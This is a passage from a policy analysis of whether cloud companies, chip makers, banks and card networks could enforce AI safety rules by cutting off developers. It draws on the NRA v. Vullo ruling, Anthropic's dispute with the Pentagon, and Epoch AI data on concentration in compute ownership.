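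The Supreme Court restated the limit on such pressure in NRA v. Vullo (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. She had also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with such groups. The justices unanimously held that the allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. When deciding whether an official coerced a company, courts can consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. An appeals court nevertheless decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

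The California court relied on Vullo's case in Anthropic's lawsuit. The government had argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. The judge replied that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking a company's business relationships, and found that officials had punished Anthropic largely for its public criticism. The Washington court, however, found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute. A developer that had only skipped a required safety test would have a weaker claim than Anthropic, unless officials had also attacked its opinions.

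In an August 2025 order on fair banking, President Trump told federal regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance to banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business activities. A bank that dropped an AI developer merely because the developer's untested models were embarrassing could now be investigated. The order does not cover cloud companies, and it cannot override a statute, so Congress could still require banks to refuse developers that lacked a certain certificate.

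### A published duty and a private threat

Suppose an official wants the cloud company in the running example to stop renting its 20,000 chips to a developer. Under a published duty, an agency would first find that the developer had broken a particular rule, send it the reasons and list the developer as suspended in a public register. The cloud company would have to stop renting to the developer within a fixed time, and the developer could ask a court to overturn the finding.

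The official might instead phone the cloud company, say that the customer is dangerous, and mention an unrelated competition investigation. The company could then close the account and call this a commercial decision. The developer might never learn about the call, and a court could not act without evidence of it. The developer loses access to the chips under either method, but it can learn what it must do to regain access only if the official uses the published duty.

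Civil-liberties groups have reason to worry about giving the government either power, because a gatekeeper can damage a business before any court has heard its side, and officials can choose targets for political reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported Anthropic in the Washington case in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials later warned that the appeals court's decision could discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government pressured Anthropic for keeping safety restrictions. If a law let officials cut off computing, an administration that disliked a developer's precautions could use it for the same purpose.

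The usual safeguard proposed is a statute that requires notice, reasons and independent review. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The laws behind the Pentagon's designations already required written findings, including that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Hegseth announced his decision four days before he signed the formal determination. The four-page memorandum that gave the government's reasons was dated 2 March, three days after the announcement.

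The two courts also disagreed about how much protection Anthropic should have had.

| Question | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply-chain risk under the law in question? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
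| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, later review was enough |

The laws used different definitions, which explains the first two differences. The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The National Law Review suggests that this reading would let the government designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer for non-payment. A cloud company that built a shutdown system to comply with an AI safety law might face the same problem unless the law protected it.

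The third and fourth differences are harder to avoid through careful drafting. Judges read much the same history and reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive and its need to hurry. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the government opposed the request and that the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

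A compute law could make procedural failures matter sooner by stating that a provider's duty begins only when the agency publishes its findings and notifies the developer. An announcement on social media would then have no legal effect on providers. The law could also bar officials from privately asking providers to cut off a developer. The developer would still need a way to discover such requests, so it would help to require providers to log every government request and show the log to a court.

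Whether a hearing should come before or after a cutoff depends on what the provider would shut down. At the speed calculated earlier, 20,000 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in ten days, more than two-thirds of the EU's threshold, so a dangerous run could get much further during a ten-day wait for a hearing. Pausing the run for those ten days would waste $9.6 million of computing at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, but the developer could resume from its saved progress if it won. A hospital that depends on a finished model cannot wait so easily. The law could let providers pause training immediately, with a quick hearing afterward, and require a hearing before they cut off existing users, except in an emergency.

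The developer would also need its chips back after a successful appeal. The cloud company may have rented them to somebody else, or may want to avoid a customer that has attracted official attention, as Visa and Mastercard apparently did with Backpage. The law could require the provider to reserve the chips during a short suspension and restore the contract if the developer won, with the government paying for the time they sat idle.

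## Ownership data: who depends on intermediaries, compared with banking

A cloud company can cut off an AI developer's computing power only if the developer rents its chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta use much of theirs for their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent the rest, mostly from companies on that list.

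### How concentrated each stage is

| Stage | Largest firms | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | Sole supplier | Position as of 2024 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | 75% | Revenue from making chips for other companies, third quarter of 2026 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 80–95% | Estimated market share, 2025 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | Revenue from all cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 |
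| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | Estimated computing power, end of 2025 |

The first stage is the most concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that the most advanced chip factories need, according to *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. TSMC's share comes from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) and includes chips for phones and cars. For the previous quarter, Counterpoint put it at 73%, and the research firm TrendForce put it at 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, because it makes the leading designs of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

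Nvidia's share is less certain. The range in the table comes from Grunewald and Fist and may leave out chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own TPU chips provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. That is about a fifth of the roughly 20 million that chip makers had sold worldwide, so Nvidia's share can be at most about 80%, and counting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei would lower it further. Google now also sells TPUs to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so a developer that Nvidia refused might find another seller.

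Nvidia also depends on its buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, an average of 10 to 12.5% each. Being required to refuse one of these customers would cost Nvidia far more than being required to refuse a reseller in Singapore.

The cloud figure is a poor guide to who could stop an AI developer, because AI services make up only about a third of that market. CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing, has just 2% of the market, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), but it is one of OpenAI's three main suppliers. The ownership figure is more relevant to training, though it is based on company disclosures and analysts' estimates and omits some chips.

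### Who owns and who rents

A regulator can't tell from ownership alone which developers use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Computing used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
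|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

On these median estimates, Google, Meta and xAI accounted for 52% of the computing the five used, and they ran most of it on their own or their parent companies' chips. A duty that applied only when a cloud company served an outside customer would have missed about half of frontier computing. The intervals are wide, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is clearly too large to leave out of a safety law.

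The next table gives estimates of what would happen in the first three months if every supplier of a given kind refused to serve a developer. The estimates are based on the ownership figures and on how each business works, and nobody has tested them.

| Developer | Chip makers | Cloud companies | Card networks | Banks (no new loans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Slows expansion | Does little | Stops some AI subscriptions | Does little |
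| Meta | Slows expansion | Slows training | Does little | Slows expansion |
| xAI | Slows expansion | Does little | Stops many subscriptions | Slows expansion |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Slows expansion, through their cloud companies | Stops training and sales | Stops card subscriptions | Slows expansion |
| Small laboratory | Does little | Stops training and sales | May stop most sales | Does little |
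| Publisher of free model weights | Does little | Stops the next model only | Does little | Does little |
| Chinese state-backed developer (foreign suppliers only) | Slows training | Ends rentals abroad | Stops some foreign sales | Does little |

Losing insurance would do little harm to any of the developers within three months, though a small laboratory might lose business customers that require it. Losing every bank account would be far worse than losing a loan, because a company with no account cannot pay its staff or its electricity bill. Google would be as vulnerable to this as a start-up. Governments cut companies off from banks through sanctions, and doing so over a missed safety test would be extreme.

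### Developers with their own chips

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 20,000 chips in the running example would be less than 1% of that. At the speed assumed earlier, a tenth of Meta's capacity could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days, so refusing to sell Meta more chips would not keep it below any current threshold.

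A developer that could buy no more chips would feel the effect later. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If rivals that started level with the developer kept up that pace, it would have a sixteenth of their computing power after two years. That would be a severe penalty for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but hardly one for a company content to train one dangerous model with the chips it has.

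Even developers that build their own data centres depend partly on outsiders. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a site that Meta is building. Meta has also signed large deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These outsiders could refuse to provide new capacity, but an investor in a finished building would rarely gain by closing it.

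### Developers that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models on rented chips, so cloud companies control both their training and their sales. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 42% of Anthropic's estimated total. Amazon could have interrupted all the computing on that campus without any other provider's help.

Anthropic has since reduced its dependence on any one provider. In April 2026 it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave. By May it had also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its three main suppliers. One provider's refusal to supply either developer would now do less damage, so a safety rule would have to bind all the providers.

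If all of them did refuse, a large developer would find it much harder to relocate than a small one. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A developer that needed 20,000 would require 0.125% of them, whereas replacing all of OpenAI's computing would take about 11%. No provider could supply that much from spare capacity or without being noticed.

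Both companies may become less dependent. Epoch AI reports that they are interested in investing in their own computing, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A developer that owned its chips but kept them in someone else's data centre would still depend on the operator for power and cooling.

A small laboratory usually has no such choices. It may rent from one cloud provider, take payment by card and have only a few months of cash, so almost any refusal of service could close it. The blog Interconnected argued that customer checks by cloud companies would help AI start-ups, because large cloud companies would take over compliance work that few start-ups can afford. That is plausible for checks against sanctions lists, but a laboratory would have to earn and pay for a safety certificate before the cloud company could check it.

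### Free weights and state support

The publisher of a free model needs chips to train it, like any other developer. Once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), cutting off the publisher cannot bring them back. A check before training is therefore far more useful for these publishers than a threat to cut off sales afterwards, especially if the publisher earns nothing from the model.

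State-backed developers can keep domestic suppliers even if they lose foreign ones. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is fewer than Anthropic alone was using. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would bring the total to roughly OpenAI's level.

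Nvidia shipped more AI chips in China in 2025 than all Chinese suppliers combined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. But Epoch AI, which measures total rated speed rather than number of chips, found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Both can be true because Nvidia had slowed the chips it designed for China to satisfy American export rules. On either measure, American chip makers can slow China's developers but can no longer stop them. Chinese banks and cloud companies would refuse a favoured developer only if their own government told them to.

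### How customers pay

It is unclear how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes through cards, app stores and corporate invoices, so the effect of a card network's refusal is harder to judge than that of a cloud company's. Many businesses buy through a cloud company instead of paying the developer. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude alongside its other services and bills its customers itself. Including the computing that cloud companies use for such sales would add roughly 25% to Epoch AI's computing estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company can so withhold income from a developer as well as chips, and an acquiring bank may never see a payment addressed to the developer for these sales.

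These sales also make published revenue hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount of each sale as revenue, then pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted 20% of the sale and did not pay for the computing. A $100 sale through a cloud company added $100 to Anthropic's revenue but $20 to OpenAI's. A regulator that set fines or thresholds by revenue would have treated the two companies differently for the same sale.

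### Gatekeepers with a stake in the outcome

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines three partnerships, using company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return the cloud companies received shares, rights to some revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

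Such a stake makes refusal more expensive. In the earlier example, a provider earned $500 million in profit from a large developer and faced a fine of $20 billion, so it would refuse once the chance of the fine passed 2.5%. Suppose it also owns 10% of the developer, the developer is worth $300 billion, and a cut-off would reduce that value by a tenth. Refusing would then cost the provider another $3 billion, so it would refuse only if the chance of the fine exceeded 17.5%.

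A provider may also have reason to refuse customers too readily. The FTC points out that all three cloud companies in the study build AI models themselves. FTC staff were concerned that they might limit other developers' access to computing and use partners' confidential information to improve competing products. One cloud company described what it learned from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". An employee of one of the companies complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. A safety rule would give such a provider a respectable reason to turn away a smaller competitor.

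The FTC's staff described risks but did not find that any company had broken the law, and they warned that the three partnerships they studied might not be typical. But later deals have tied the companies together more closely. Google, which trains the Gemini models, now rents computing capacity to OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic. SpaceX rents capacity to Google and Anthropic, both of which compete with its own Grok models, and Anthropic may pay it up to $15 billion a year. If SpaceX had to decide whether Anthropic's safety tests were adequate, it would weigh that rent against the chance to weaken a rival.

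A public register of compliant developers would remove most of this discretion, because SpaceX would only have to look up Anthropic's name. A provider might still choose which unusual activity to report, or how quickly to restore service after a suspension. The law could require a separate compliance team to make those decisions, and forbid that team from passing customers' information to the people building models.

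A register cannot solve the problem when a company supplies itself. To act as a gatekeeper, Google's data-centre staff would have to refuse chips to Google DeepMind, and both answer to the same chief executive. An outside inspector could check the company's records, but that would be direct regulation of a developer, without an independent gatekeeper.

Banking has less of this problem because American law generally restricts banks from owning ordinary commercial companies, and a bank that handles a shop's card payments rarely sells the same goods.

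### Where refusal works better in banking

A merchant needs a new approval for every card payment, whereas chips keep working after delivery. Rented computing is more like card payments, because the provider supplies it hour by hour. Merchants therefore depend more on intermediaries than AI developers do, mainly because developers supply half of frontier computing themselves. Google, for example, can train on its own machines, while a merchant cannot approve its own Visa payments.

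Card networks also have a reach that no compute provider has. Visa can make one rule for thousands of banks, and those banks share a list of excluded merchants. OpenAI has separate contracts with at least five providers, each of which would have to learn of a violation and act on it. Microsoft also resells some computing that it gets from specialist providers, so two companies could each assume that the other had checked the developer. A law would have to specify which of them is responsible.

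Nvidia's role is the closest to Visa's, since it can attach conditions to the chips that cloud companies need. But Google and Amazon also design their own chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the chips these three companies design, and it knows even less than Nvidia about what a developer does with them.

Banks also have less to judge, because they check identities rather than safety. Interconnected expected large cloud companies to manage identity checks easily, since they already meet the demanding compliance requirements of the banks they serve. That experience helps with keeping records and securing data, but it never required a cloud company to assess a safety test or choose which of a bank's customers to drop.

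Government supervisors examine banks' customer files and can fine a bank or restrict its business if its checks are poor, and the Financial Action Task Force sets international standards for these checks. No agency routinely examines how cloud companies check their customers, and no international body sets a standard for doing so. Copying banking's supervisors and standards would not guarantee that cloud companies' checks work, because it is still unclear how much crime banks' money-laundering checks prevent.

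### Where refusal works better in computing

The United States has more than 4,000 banks, 36 of them with assets of over $100 billion, according to the blog Interconnected, so a fraudster refused by one can try many others. By contrast, the blog listed only a few American cloud companies that mattered for AI. With so few, a regulator can inspect every one, and a developer soon runs out of places to apply. Interconnected also argued that large providers can more easily afford compliance work, which would make it harder for new ones to enter the market. A rule that relies on this chokepoint could therefore strengthen it and reduce competition.

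Cloud companies would have far fewer customers to examine closely than banks do. Suppose a rule applied to anyone using at least 20,000 H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers were using about 6.1 million of the 16 million in operation. If other customers had used all the rest in blocks of exactly 20,000, there would have been fewer than 500 of them worldwide. The real number must have been smaller, because much of that computing was in smaller installations. A compute agency could read every file, since it would have hundreds rather than banking's millions of suspicious-activity reports. Providers could thoroughly check each large customer instead of dropping whole categories of customers. This advantage shrinks as the world's stock of chips grows, unless the agency raises its threshold.

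Providers can also see more of the relevant activity than banks can. A bank knows that a company paid an invoice, but usually not what the company did with the goods. A cloud company can tell from its usage meters within days that a supposedly small experiment has become much larger.

Data centres are hard to hide or move. OpenAI's suppliers were providing it with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A bank customer can send money to another country in seconds, and a developer can copy a half-trained model there almost as easily, but the developer can continue training it only where a suitable data centre already exists.

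In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues from Oxford and the Australian National University counted the public cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, which customers can choose as the location for their work. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of five types of Nvidia chip. China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the most powerful type.

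On those figures, two governments could have covered every H100 that the six providers offered to the public, whereas a money-laundering rule needs the cooperation of almost every country with a bank. But the census counted regions, not chips, so a region with a hundred H100s counted the same as one with ten thousand. It also left out TPUs, private clusters and smaller providers. The census is three years old, and countries such as Malaysia have since imported large numbers of advanced chips. More governments would probably have to agree now, though still far fewer than in banking.

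A country with neither leading developers nor a large market could still use this power by setting conditions on data centres within its borders. But most countries had no public cloud region from any of the six providers.

When AI chips are scarce, a developer has more trouble replacing a provider that refuses to serve it. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A developer that lost its provider would have had to outbid other customers for new capacity, while the provider could quickly have rented the chips to someone else. Bank accounts are not scarce in this way, so a merchant that switches banks does not have to wait for another merchant to give up its account.

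Scarcity may not help providers stay independent for long, because the largest developers are taking a growing share of the chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing, grow a third faster each year than the total, and use about 80% of it within five years. A cloud company could easily monitor two such customers, but it would find refusing one much harder because it would have almost nobody else to rent its chips to.
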